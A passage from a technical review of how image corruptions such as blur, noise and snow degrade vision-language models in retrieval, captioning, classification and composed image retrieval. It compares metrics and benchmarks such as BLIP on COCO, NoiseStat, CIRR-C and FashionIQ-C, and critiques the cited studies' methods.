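RSUM understates the damage to retrieval. When BLIP searches for captions on COCO, corruption lowers R@1 by 18.3%, but R@5 by only 10.6% (from 95.4 to 85.3) and R@10 by 8.0% (from 97.8 to 90.0).

R@1 can penalize small errors heavily. A photograph counts as a complete miss whenever a wrong caption ranks above every correct one, even if the wrong caption differs from a correct one by a single word. On the same photograph, a captioning model that mistakes a frisbee for a ball keeps most of its BLEU and ROUGE-L scores. R@1 also depends on gallery size, whereas caption scores don't use a gallery.

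Splitting the averages by corruption type shows how much the choice matters. Each figure below is BLIP's relative drop on COCO, averaged over the five severities. R@1 is for searches from a picture to its captions.

| Corruption | Retrieval, R@1 | Captioning, ROUGE-L | Captioning, CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 62.5% | 32.5% | 65.6% |
| Pixelation | 31.4% | 22.0% | 48.5% |
| Stylisation | 32.6% | 22.0% | 48.5% |
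| Motion blur | 19.6% | 17.8% | 36.8% |
| Defocus blur | 16.9% | 15.2% | 31.1% |
| Snow | 28.7% | 12.7% | 28.2% |
| Elastic stretching | 13.9% | 12.2% | 27.4% |
| Contrast | 15.0% | 11.3% | 26.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 14.3% | 11.2% | 24.6% |
| Impulse noise | 16.0% | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| Shot noise | 14.3% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Frost | 15.4% | 7.3% | 16.3% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 5.0% | 12.9% |
| Speckle noise | 9.0% | 5.5% | 12.6% |
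| JPEG compression | 5.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Brightness | 3.3% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| Glass blur | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.9% |

BLIP's performance drops less in captioning than in retrieval under all 17 corruptions when captions are scored by ROUGE-L, but it drops more in captioning under 16 of them when captions are scored by CIDEr. The exception is snow, where captioning drops slightly less.

Qiu and colleagues observe that CIDEr is the score most sensitive to corruption and conclude that it is informative for testing robustness. This sensitivity helps rank captioning models, but it doesn't establish whether a 26% drop in CIDEr is worse for a user than an 18% drop in R@1. Comparing the tasks directly would require judging both by the same standard. For example, people could mark each caption that BLIP writes and each caption that it retrieves as acceptable or not for the original photograph. Qiu and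 colleagues did not run such a test.

### Captioning models built on language models

Besides BLIP and GRIT, the captioning test includes LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, which connect an image encoder to a large language model. Qiu and colleagues report a single unnamed metric for these three. It is almost certainly ROUGE-L, because the BLIP and GRIT rows in the same table match those two models' ROUGE-L scores exactly.

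| Model | Clean ROUGE-L | Drop, published | Drop, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 60.0 | 16.8% | 11.9% |
| GRIT | 60.7 | 14.2% | 9.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 64.2 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| LLaVA | 68.6 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 71.1 | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The error affects only the averages for the two older models, so the published table wrongly makes the three newer ones look much more robust by comparison. The corrected drops range from 8.5% to 11.9%, and by this measure GRIT is more robust than two of the three models with a large language model. The newer models do write better captions for both clean and corrupted photographs, if ROUGE-L is a fair measure of caption quality.

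Models with similar average scores are weak against different corruptions. Zoom blur lowers BLIP's ROUGE-L by 32.5% and GRIT's by 29.8%, but lowers the three newer models' scores by only 15% to 19%. Snow lowers GRIT's score by 8.4%, BLIP's by 12.7%, and the newer models' by 14% to 18%. For BLIP-2, stylisation is slightly worse than zoom blur.

None of the three models was tested on retrieval, so their scores can't show whether they would do better or worse at retrieval than at captioning. The most that can be said is that their drops in ROUGE-L are about the same size as BLIP's drop in RSUM.

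### Visual reasoning and visual entailment

Qiu and colleagues also tested two classification tasks. In visual reasoning, on the NLVR2 test set, the model decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of pictures. In visual entailment, on the SNLI-VE test set, it decides whether a sentence follows from a picture, contradicts it or does neither.

Corruption lowers fine-tuned TCL's accuracy on the NLVR2 test set from 81.33% to 77.77%, a relative drop of 4.4%, and on the SNLI-VE test set from 80.29% to 76.85%, a drop of 4.3%. Its retrieval score, RSUM, falls by 13.3% on COCO and 10.0% on Flickr30K. These drops are two to three times as large, so classification looks more robust than retrieval.

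Much of that difference comes from guessing. A model that ignores the pictures would still get about 50% of the reasoning questions right and, if the three labels are equally common, about 33% of the entailment questions. A random ranking of 25,000 COCO captions would put a correct one first for only 0.02% of the pictures. One can correct for this by counting only the accuracy above chance:

loss above chance = (clean − corrupted) / (clean − chance)

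For TCL this gives 3.56 / 31.33, or 11.4%, in visual reasoning and 3.44 / 46.96, or 7.3%, in visual entailment. The loss in visual reasoning is then about as large as the loss in RSUM. The correction is crude because a model's errors under corruption are not simply random guesses, but it shows that relative drops in accuracy and recall should not be compared directly.

Some of the other visual reasoning results look unreliable. ALBEF's score falls from 83.14% to 52.76%, by far the largest loss. It is also near 53% when only the brightness changes, and 53.26% when the pictures are untouched and the sentences are rewritten in the active voice. A model that reads clean pictures correctly wouldn't fail at that, so the run probably had a technical fault. This weakens the case for TCL's extra training objective, which depends largely on this comparison with ALBEF.

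BLIP's 7.3% drop in visual reasoning is also doubtful. Nearly all of its accuracies on corrupted pictures are multiples of 1/195, as would happen if Qiu and colleagues had scored 39 items at each of the five severities instead of the 6,967 in the full test set. For example, its accuracy under defocus blur is 85.64%, or 167/195. This is higher than its clean accuracy of 83.08%, which can easily happen with so few items.

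*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of comparing different models by testing CLIP-BART on several tasks. CLIP-BART passes CLIP's picture features to a language model and gives every answer as text. The study applied 20 image corruptions and reports results at severity 5. After full fine-tuning, the model lost 9.7% of its accuracy on NLVR2, 10.8% and 15.1% on two visual question-answering datasets, and 31.6% of its CIDEr score on COCO captions. The CIDEr loss varied only from 30.1% to 32.3% across eleven adaptation methods.

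There was no retrieval test, but captioning can be compared with visual reasoning. Corruption removed 31% of CLIP-BART's lead over guessing on NLVR2, almost the same share as its loss in CIDEr. Captioning looks three times as fragile in these numbers because they include the accuracy that guessing alone would achieve, and CLIP-BART's clean accuracy on NLVR2 was only 73.01%. One of the 20 corruptions replaces the photograph with a plain white picture. Including it in the averages would widen the gap, because a model can still guess some answers from the question but has nothing to caption.

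### Which corruptions hurt each task

The order of the corruptions by damage varies less between retrieval and captioning than the size of the losses does. For BLIP, the rankings by damage to R@1 and to CIDEr have a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. Zoom blur, pixelation and stylisation do the most harm to both tasks, and JPEG compression, brightness and glass blur do the least. This may be because both copies of BLIP begin with the same kind of image encoder, and the task-specific parts cannot recover information the encoder misses.

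Snow and elastic stretching are the most interesting departures from that order. Snow is the fourth most harmful corruption for retrieval and the sixth for captioning, while elastic stretching is twelfth and seventh. COCO contains many skiing photographs, so artificial snow may push captions of real snow scenes up the search results. A captioning model that adds "in the snow" to an otherwise correct sentence loses only a few points. Qiu and colleagues did not examine which wrong captions the searches returned, so this explanation is a guess.

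They also found zoom blur the most harmful corruption in the classification tasks, while the mildest was glass blur for visual reasoning and brightness for visual entailment. They write that zoom blur has the highest impact across five tasks, but the evidence covers only four, because the fifth is generating images from text and takes no image as input.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison with current models, running retrieval and captioning separately on the same corrupted photographs. Researchers have mostly studied only one of the two tasks.

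For retrieval, Mao and colleagues reuse the 85 image settings of Qiu and colleagues, but only for query pictures, and report a separate RSUM for each search direction. SnapBench, by Chen and colleagues, tests sixteen retrieval models but not captioning.

Work on text generation has moved from captioning to question answering. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts the ImageNet-C corruptions to a broad range of multimodal benchmarks. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) ranks the corruptions that most reduce the scores of Gemma 3, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL models on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with pictures. At the highest severity, zoom blur is again among the worst for Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5, along with elastic stretching and upsampling. At the lowest severity, glass blur reduces scores the most for all three model families, although it was the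 mildest corruption for BLIP in both captioning and retrieval. Exam pictures often contain labels and small print, and glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels, which makes letters unreadable long before it makes larger objects unrecognisable. If that is the reason, the ranking of corruptions depends on the visual detail a task requires, and rankings from photograph retrieval would not apply to searches through screenshots or scanned pages.

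Two studies measure both retrieval and generation, *RobustVisRAG* (2026) with degraded document pages and *Fix Before Search* (2026) with altered query pictures. In both, the generated answer depends on what the search found. A wrong answer can come from a failed search, a misread picture or both, so the final score alone cannot show which step is more fragile.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) comes closest to explaining why the two tasks might differ inside one model. It adds noise, blur and snow to photographs from Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, and tests how well information about the picture survives in multimodal models. It tests this in the image encoder, after the projection that passes the encoder's output to the language model, and in the written answer. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT especially, the projected features were less robust than both the encoder's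 features and the answers. The projection held up better in the BLIP family.

These tests used simple classifiers on the features, not a search, but they suggest that where a system takes its embedding from could affect how well it tolerates corruption. CLIP's embedding comes straight from its image encoder, while a VLM-based embedding model also passes the image through a projection and a language model. A direct test would compare both kinds of embedding from the same underlying model, using the same corrupted photographs as for its captions.

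## Text searches over a collection of corrupted images

When someone searches a photo archive or an online shop by typing a description, the query is clean text and any corrupted images are in the gallery. Qiu and colleagues tested this case with captions as queries. Other studies use category names, product descriptions or descriptions of pedestrians, and a few use galleries that mix different kinds of pictures.

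### Turning the query into pictures

In *Category-level Text-to-Image Retrieval Improved*, Khan, Stojnić and colleagues study searches in which the user types the name of a category, such as "dog", and wants every picture of a dog in the collection. CLIP can do this alone, but Khan and colleagues add a comparison of pictures with pictures:

1. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, receives the prompt "A photo of a dog" and produces five pictures from different random starting points. The main experiments use Stable Diffusion.
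2. DINOv2, an image encoder that learned from pictures without captions, embeds the five generated pictures and every gallery picture.
3. A small network merges the five embeddings into one weighted average.
4. The dot product of this average with a gallery picture's embedding gives a picture score, and CLIP gives a text score for the same gallery picture. The search ranks the gallery by a mixture of the two:

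s = (1 − λ) · text score + λ · picture score

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Khan and colleagues trained λ and the merging network on about 390,000 generated pictures, after removing categories that match those in the test collections. They kept CLIP and DINOv2 unchanged.

The metric is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a search ranks all the correct pictures near the top. If a gallery contains three pictures of dogs and a search for "dog" ranks them first, third and sixth, the fractions of correct results up to those ranks are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 0.72. The mAP is the mean of this average over all queries, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

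| Search over clean ImageNet pictures | mAP |
|---|---|
| Category name only, CLIP | 64.9 |
| Generated pictures only, CLIP's image encoder | 32.1 |
| Generated pictures only, DINOv2 | 63.9 |
| CLIP text score and DINOv2 picture score, equal weights | 73.2 |
| Full method, trained weights | 73.8 |

On ImageNet, almost all of the gain comes from adding DINOv2, and training the weights adds only 0.6 points. Training matters more across 15 collections, where CLIP's text search averages 62.6, a version with λ fixed at 0.5 averages 63.2, and the full method averages 68.0. Generating one picture instead of five still gives 67.1.

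The method fails when the generator draws a category incorrectly. For example, Stable Diffusion left out the hammerhead shark's hammer-shaped head, and the search then confused the shark with similar animals. The method helped where the category name itself misleads CLIP, as with pigs and guinea pigs.

### Losses on ImageNet-C

Khan and colleagues then searched ImageNet-C. The text-only baseline lost 6.3% at severity 1 and 30.9% at severity 5, while the full method lost 3.9% and 23.5%.

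These are losses in mAP, but the paper doesn't specify whether they are relative or in points. Elsewhere it calls a fall from 68.0 to 67.8 a drop of 0.2%, which is the difference in points (the relative drop would round to 0.3%), so the ImageNet-C losses are probably in points too. The table shows what each reading implies, assuming that the baseline is CLIP, the paper's default, and that the clean scores are those above.

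| Reading | Search | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 5 | Relative drop at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Text only | 64.9 | 58.6 | 34.0 | 47.6% |
| Points | Full method | 73.8 | 69.9 | 50.3 | 31.8% |
| Relative | Text only | 64.9 | 60.8 | 44.8 | 30.9% |
| Relative | Full method | 73.8 | 70.9 | 56.5 | 23.5% |

The full method is more robust than text search under either interpretation of the losses. Its lead grows from 8.9 points on clean images to 16.3 points at severity 5 if the losses are in points, or to 11.6 points if they are relative.

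### Why comparing pictures might help

One possible reason is that a generated picture gives the search more to match than a word does. A picture of a dog shows its shape, fur, colours and typical surroundings, and some of these remain visible in blurred or noisy gallery images. CLIP also places texts and pictures far apart in its embedding space. Khan and colleagues call this the modality gap, and their method tries to bridge it.

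The choice of encoder could explain the result equally well, because the baseline uses only CLIP while the full method also uses DINOv2. Comparing pictures isn't better in itself. With CLIP's image encoder, the generated pictures scored only 32.1 on clean ImageNet, and mixing them equally with the text score lowered the result from 64.9 to 51.3.

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) provides independent evidence that DINOv2 reacts less to how a picture was processed. The study trained simple classifiers to predict a picture's JPEG quality, sharpening and resizing from the embeddings of 47 encoders. The classifiers did best on CLIP-type encoders and generally worst on self-supervised ones such as DINOv2, which learn from pictures alone. Self-supervised training usually alters its pictures heavily, for instance in colour and geometry, while CLIP's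 training does not. When a CLIP-type model was trained with such alterations, its embeddings retained less information about processing. The processing changes in the study were mild and often invisible to people, so the finding may not extend to severity 5.

A third explanation is that the two encoders make different mistakes, so a mixture of their scores is steadier than either score alone. In that case, almost any good second encoder would help. To separate the three explanations, one could run DINOv2's picture score alone on ImageNet-C, then run the full method with a second CLIP-type model in place of DINOv2. Khan and colleagues compare only the text baseline and the full method on ImageNet-C.

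### Fashion photographs

Maiti and Chowdhury, in *NoiseStat*, tested product search with 10,000 pairs of photographs and descriptions from Fashion200k. They compared CLIP, SigLIP and its successor SigLIP-2 with AltCLIP, which has a different text encoder from CLIP, and FashionCLIP, a CLIP model trained on fashion products. They ran three kinds of search:

- clean descriptions over a gallery of corrupted photographs
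- corrupted photographs as queries over a gallery of clean ones
- descriptions with typing errors, missing words and similar faults over a gallery of clean photographs

The photographs were corrupted in ten single ways, including noise, blur, greyscale and a black rectangle over the centre, and in three combinations of these. Each corruption was applied at only one strength. The table averages R@1 over the ten single corruptions.

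| Model | Text query, clean gallery | Text query, corrupted gallery | Relative drop | Corrupted picture query, clean gallery | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8.7 | 5.5 | 36.9% | 54.0 | 46.0% |
| AltCLIP | 16.3 | 11.0 | 32.8% | 59.8 | 40.2% |
| FashionCLIP | 24.2 | 15.5 | 35.8% | 77.0 | 23.0% |
| SigLIP | 34.2 | 26.4 | 22.8% | 85.3 | 14.7% |
| SigLIP-2 | 33.3 | 25.7 | 23.0% | 89.5 | 10.5% |

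The two SigLIP models start with the highest scores for text queries and lose the smallest share of them under corruption. Part of their advantage may come from finer input, because they divide a photograph into patches of 16 pixels, compared with 32 for the CLIP version in the test. Combined corruptions lower scores far more than single ones. With salt-and-pepper noise, motion blur and the black rectangle together, SigLIP-2 falls from 33.3% to 10.6%. Faulty descriptions do much less damage. The four single types of text fault reduce R@1 by 10% to 14% on average, although there is no way to tell whether five typing errors are as severe as a given amount of blur.

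The absolute scores are low even on clean photographs, probably because the collection contains many similar garments. Only the photograph paired with a description counts as correct, so some of the results scored as wrong might satisfy a shopper.

Whether image-to-image search is more robust to corruption than text-to-image search depends on the model. SigLIP, SigLIP-2 and FashionCLIP lose a smaller share of their performance with a corrupted image query than with a corrupted gallery, while CLIP and AltCLIP lose a larger share. The image-to-image task is also easier, because its target is the clean original of the query image, which a clean query would always find.

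Greyscale shows most clearly that a corruption's effect depends on the type of query. It lowers SigLIP's R@1 by 45% in text search, more than any other single corruption, but by only 3% with greyscale picture queries. Product descriptions often state a colour, as in "white silk blouse", but a greyscale gallery no longer shows it. A picture query can still match cut, pattern and pose.

Maiti and Chowdhury also measured the cosine similarity between each photograph's clean and corrupted embeddings. This similarity predicts search failures poorly. Greyscale moves CLIP's embeddings slightly less than Gaussian blur does (similarity of 0.934 versus 0.924), but CLIP loses 59% of its R@1 in text search under greyscale and only 23% under blur. The ranking depends on the margin, which this similarity doesn't measure.

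### Pictures of pedestrians

*STaG* (2026) presents a training method for finding photographs of a person from a written description. It adapts a model to a new photograph collection using descriptions written by a multimodal language model. The test corrupts only the gallery images, at two strengths, with Gaussian blur, motion blur, darkness plus noise, a covered area or JPEG compression.

| Model | Clean R@1 | Mild corruption | Severe corruption | Relative drop, severe |
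|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without the method | 35.99 | 34.72 | 28.87 | 19.8% |
| STaG | 44.23 | 44.04 | 37.65 | 14.9% |

Mild blur and mild darkness raised STaG's score by up to 0.38 points, so differences of that size mean little. Under severe corruption, the two models lost almost the same number of points, 7.12 and 6.58. STaG's relative drop was smaller mostly because its starting score was higher. Darkness with noise lowered the baseline's score most, by 10.22 points, and is a realistic problem for outdoor cameras, which also record at night.

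### Galleries that mix good and bad pictures

Maiti and Chowdhury used clean text and corrupted photographs to imitate marketplaces, where users upload their own pictures. But all 10,000 photographs in their test have the same corruption, while in a real marketplace a dark snapshot of one blouse competes with studio photographs of others. Khan and colleagues presumably also searched uniformly corrupted galleries, since each ImageNet-C setting covers the whole validation set. As in the invented frisbee search, a blurred target can rank high among other blurred pictures but below sharp ones.

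The closest test of a mixed gallery uses images, not text, as queries. Ramos and colleagues classified test images by the labels of the most similar images in a collection. When they gave each image in the collection a random JPEG quality, sharpening or size setting, accuracy was usually only slightly below that of a uniform collection. For some encoders, accuracy changed sharply when the setting depended on the image's category. Matching the query's setting made an image easier to retrieve, which helped when only images of the correct category matched and could hurt when only images of other categories did. JPEG compression had the largest effect, and CLIP-type encoders were the most sensitive.

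In a shop, image quality and content are often related, because a brand may supply studio photographs of new coats while private sellers photograph used ones with a phone. Ramos and colleagues tested something similar with 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same object or scene, photographed with a smartphone and with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoders had to find the other in the pair. R@1 was lower when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the query, and one model's R@1 fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

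These results don't carry over directly to text queries, which have no camera or JPEG settings. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) uses text queries to search a gallery with equal numbers of real and AI-generated pictures of similar content, and reports that retrieval models rank the generated ones higher. The design requires that searching only the generated pictures should score about as well as searching only the real ones. Equal scores on two separate galleries can therefore miss a bias that appears only when the galleries are mixed. The same could happen with sharp and compressed pictures.

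*RoCOCO* (2023) added altered photographs to a COCO gallery, made by either blending in an unrelated photograph or covering part of the scene. The BLIP model sometimes ranked an altered photograph above the clean, correct one. For the query "Two black children", it chose a picture in which one boy's face was hidden. These alterations are stress tests, and ordinary blur may not have the same effect.

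None of these experiments uses text to search a collection that mixes clean images with ordinarily corrupted ones. A simple test would corrupt a random share of the Flickr30K photographs and report recall separately for captions whose correct image is clean and captions whose correct image is corrupted. Category searches would also need mAP, because R@1 for "dog" is perfect if a clean image of a dog ranks first, even if every blurred one ranks last. Photographs taken by blind and low-vision users could provide a natural mixture, with blur, odd framing and poor exposure. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) estimates the effect of each of these faults, but on classification.

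Some users would welcome a search that ranks bad pictures lower. To give users more control over the quality of results than short queries allow, *Seeing Through Words* (2026) uses a language model to extend the query to suit the quality they want. It measures aesthetic quality rather than corruption. Ranking bad pictures lower helps someone choosing a picture for a brochure, but a family looking for its only photograph of a grandparent needs that photograph to rank first even if it is blurred.

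## Searches that combine a reference picture with a written change

Composed image retrieval uses a reference picture and a written description of how to change it to search a gallery that contains only pictures. For example, a shopper uploads a picture of a dress and types "the same, but with short sleeves", and the search should return a short-sleeved version of that dress. Since blurring the reference picture leaves the text intact, the text might make up for some of the damage.

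### From two inputs to one query

The simplest way to combine the picture and the text is to add their embeddings and scale the sum to length 1. In an invented example, an embedding has three numbers: one for cut and pattern, one for long sleeves and one for short sleeves. The reference is at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the text at (0, 0, 1), so the combined query is (0.57, 0.42, 0.71). Blur hides the pattern but leaves the outline of the sleeves, which moves the reference to (0.6, 0.8, 0).

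| Gallery picture | Picture only | Text only | Both | Both, reference blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dress, short sleeves (correct) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Same dress, long sleeves | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Different dress, short sleeves | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A search using only the reference picture or only the written change misses the correct dress, but a search using both ranks it first. Blurring the picture cuts the dress's lead over the next result to a third of its original size, but the dress still ranks first because the text is unchanged.

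Adding the picture and text embeddings makes sense only if both encoders use the same embedding space, as CLIP's do. Systems usually train the step that combines them. TIRG and CLIP4CIR feed the two embeddings side by side into a small network that produces one. Pic2Word and SEARLE turn the picture into an artificial word, which CLIP's text encoder processes as part of a sentence such as "a photo of [this dress] with short sleeves". SPRC, which builds on BLIP-2, uses several artificial words. VLM2Vec, a VLM-based embedding model, encodes the picture and the text together.

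### FashionIQ-C and CIRR-C

*Benchmarking Robustness of Text-Image Composed Retrieval* (Sun, Gu and Gong, 2023) tested six models on corrupted versions of two existing collections. FashionIQ contains dresses, shirts and tops on plain backgrounds, and CIRR contains everyday scenes. The journal version, *BenchCIR* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), added five models and revised some of the conclusions. Both versions apply the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C to the pictures and seven kinds of error to the text, each at five severities. The scores below for corrupted pictures are for the highest severity only.

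Neither version states whether the reference, the gallery or both are corrupted, but the results show that the gallery is. A text-only CLIP query uses no reference picture, yet it keeps only 19% of its clean recall at reduced contrast, which can happen only if the gallery pictures are damaged. The reference is almost certainly corrupted too, since the preprint attributes some of CLIP4CIR's losses to corrupted image features. The project page, *Benchmarking Robustness of Compositional Image Retrieval*, also cites reference pictures that deviate from the usual data as a reason for the benchmark. These scores therefore don't cover searching clean studio photographs with a bad phone picture.

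The robustness measure, γ, is 1 minus the relative drop:

γ = 1 − (R_c − R_p) / R_c

where R_c is clean recall and R_p is corrupted recall. This simplifies to R_p / R_c, the share of recall that a model keeps. Sun and colleagues use R@10. The table gives their CIRR-C scores averaged within each corruption family. The last column multiplies clean recall by the mean γ over all 15 corruptions.

| Model or query | Picture encoder | Clean R@10 | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Mean γ | Corrupted R@10 |
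|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRC | ViT-L/14 | 88.9 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 76.9 |
| SEARLE | ViT-L/14 | 67.2 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 56.5 |
| Pic2Word | ViT-L/14 | 64.8 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 53.8 |
| VLM2Vec | Qwen2-VL's | 70.1 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 53.1 |
| BIBLIP4CIR | ViT-B/16 | 79.1 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 52.5 |
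| CLIP4CIR | ResNet50x4 | 80.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 52.2 |
| CIRPLANT | ResNet152 | 68.8 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 43.4 |
| MAAF | ResNet50 | 49.9 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 25.9 |
| ARTEMIS | ResNet50 | 59.0 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 27.5 |
| TIRG | ResNet50 | 55.1 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 24.5 |
| Text only, CLIP | none for the query | 51.2 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 37.0 |
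| Picture only, CLIP | ResNet50x4 | 36.2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 21.7 |
| Picture only, ResNet50 | ResNet50 | 50.4 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 28.5 |

SPRC is the strongest model in every family and TIRG is the weakest. Reduced contrast and glass blur do the most damage to nearly all the models. The glass blur result is surprising because Qiu and colleagues found it to be one of the mildest corruptions. They averaged over severities, which explains part of the difference, and picture size may explain some of the rest.

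On FashionIQ-C, SPRC leads again, but every model keeps a smaller share of its recall than on CIRR-C.

| Model | Clean R@10 | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Mean γ | Corrupted R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRC | 41.0 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 29.2 |
| FashionViL | 23.4 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 12.3 |
| CLIP4CIR | 35.9 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 18.2 |
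| MAAF | 23.4 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 10.0 |

FashionViL, a model pretrained on fashion pictures, has a slightly higher γ than CLIP4CIR but finds a third fewer of the right garments under corruption. Sun and colleagues warn in the preprint that a low clean score raises γ. Its γ on pixelated pictures is 1.09, because its R@10 rises from 23.4 to 25.7. Pixelation is unlikely to be what helps. FashionViL was the only model that Sun and colleagues ran outside their common test program, so its clean and corrupted runs may differ in some other way.

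### Does more pretraining data help?

The preprint compares three models pretrained on image-text pairs with three smaller ones, TIRG, MAAF and ARTEMIS. The smaller models combine an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 with a randomly initialized LSTM, an older type of text network. The three larger models are more robust on average, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the data used to pretrain them.

The amount of training data explains little of the difference in robustness within the larger group. CLIP4CIR was trained on 400 million pairs, about 60 times as many as CIRPLANT's 6.5 million, but their mean γ values on CIRR-C are 0.65 and 0.63. FashionViL had only 1.35 million pairs and matches CLIP4CIR on FashionIQ-C. Among the models added in 2026, SPRC is far more robust than CLIP4CIR, although the journal version lists only 130 million pairs for models of the BLIP family. That figure probably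 understates SPRC's training data, because BLIP-2 starts from an image encoder that was already trained.

The journal version includes a better test, in which Sun and colleagues gave CLIP4CIR a ViT-L/14 picture encoder and changed only the pretraining data. They used LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B, web collections whose names give their approximate number of image-text pairs. The LAION-2B version was more robust than the LAION-400M version, which supports the claim about size. However, the DataComp-1B version was more robust than the LAION-2B version, although it was trained on about half as many pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute this to better data, and their final conclusions stress quality over size. The Flickr30K and COCO results lacked such a controlled comparison, though this one has only one model per collection and one increase in size.

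### Does aligned text steady a corrupted picture?

The second claim is that text helps when it shares an embedding space with the picture and harms when it comes from a separate encoder. To test the first half, Sun and colleagues compare CLIP4CIR with a CLIP query that uses the same encoder but only the picture. CLIP4CIR has higher clean recall and a higher mean γ (0.65 against 0.60).

CLIP4CIR is more robust on average but not under every corruption, although the preprint describes it as consistently more robust. Its γ is higher for 11 of the 15 corruptions, equal for brightness, and lower for glass blur, contrast and elastic stretching. The text-only query also keeps the least recall under those three, between 19% and 40%. Clean text can plausibly compensate for a corrupted reference picture but not for gallery pictures that are too corrupted for the model to recognize. CLIP4CIR still finds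 more correct pictures than the picture-only query under all three.

The text-only query, with a mean γ of 0.72, is more robust than CLIP4CIR. The combined query's robustness falls between that of the picture alone and the text alone, as one would expect if clean text only reduces the effect of a corrupted picture. The preprint's appendix similarly suggests that a corrupted picture makes the combined query less robust. Combining the inputs is still worthwhile, because CLIP4CIR's recall under corruption is 52.2, well above the text-only query's 37.0.

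The two queries also differ in training. CLIP4CIR was trained on examples that each contain a reference picture, a written change and a target picture, while the picture-only query uses CLIP without further training. To isolate the effect of the text, one could run CLIP4CIR on the same corrupted pictures with and without its text input, or add CLIP's picture and text embeddings together without further training.

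The evidence that separate text encoders harm robustness is weaker. TIRG, MAAF and ARTEMIS all have a lower mean γ than the picture-only ResNet50 query and find fewer correct pictures under corruption. But their text encoder, an LSTM with no pretraining and a vocabulary taken from the test collection's captions, differs from CLIP's in more than its embedding space. The lack of pretraining could cause the same harm as a separate embedding space. Training a fusion network on clean pictures could also make the system depend on details that corruption removes, whatever the text encoder.

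### Fine-tuning, fusion and the picture encoder

The journal version adds that fine-tuning on composed queries improves recall but tends to reduce robustness. Pic2Word and SEARLE, which had no such training, keep 83% and 84% of their recall under corruption, while the fine-tuned CLIP4CIR keeps 65%. Zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP showed a milder form of this trade-off on Flickr30K and COCO.

SPRC doesn't fit the pattern, since it is fine-tuned and has both the best clean recall and the highest γ. The picture encoder is a simpler explanation for the ranking. The three most robust models on CIRR-C all use ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, whereas CLIP4CIR uses a convolutional ResNet. CLIP4CIR and SEARLE differ in encoder, fusion method and fine-tuning, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

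Sun and colleagues isolate the effect of the fusion method in the three small models, which share the same encoders. MAAF, whose transformer lets words and picture regions interact in most detail, has the highest γ on CIRR-C, and they conclude that richer interaction promotes robustness. The evidence for this is weak, because MAAF also has the lowest clean recall of the three, ARTEMIS finds more correct pictures under corruption, and MAAF has the lowest γ on FashionIQ-C.

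### Queries that don't need the picture

A model can also get a high γ by ignoring the reference picture. In *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) tested eleven embedding models on clean queries, using both inputs, only the text or only the picture. For 83.6% of CIRR queries and 32.2% of FashionIQ queries, at least one model put the target in its top ten from a single input. An instruction such as "Show three bottles of soft drink" practically describes the target, so the reference adds little.

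Removing the reference picture is the most extreme corruption, yet some models keep most of their recall on CIRR without it. Rzen-Embed's R@10 falls from 70.1 to 56.7, a relative drop of 19%, and that of the 8B version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding falls from 70.1 to 46.6, or 34%. On FashionIQ, the same two models lose more than half of their recall. This weaker dependence on the picture in CIRR may also explain why models look more robust on CIRR-C. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between the collections to the fine differences between garments, and both explanations may be right.

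The any-of-eleven rule is generous, as the best single model solves only 64.4% of CIRR queries from one input. Human reviewers checked 4,741 queries from four collections that no model could solve from one input, and accepted only 1,689 as well formed. In the rejected queries, many pictures often fitted the request equally well. On the validated CIRR queries, the 8B model's R@10 is 24.1. Running the 15 corruptions on these queries would test much more directly whether text reduces the effect of image corruption when the search needs the picture.

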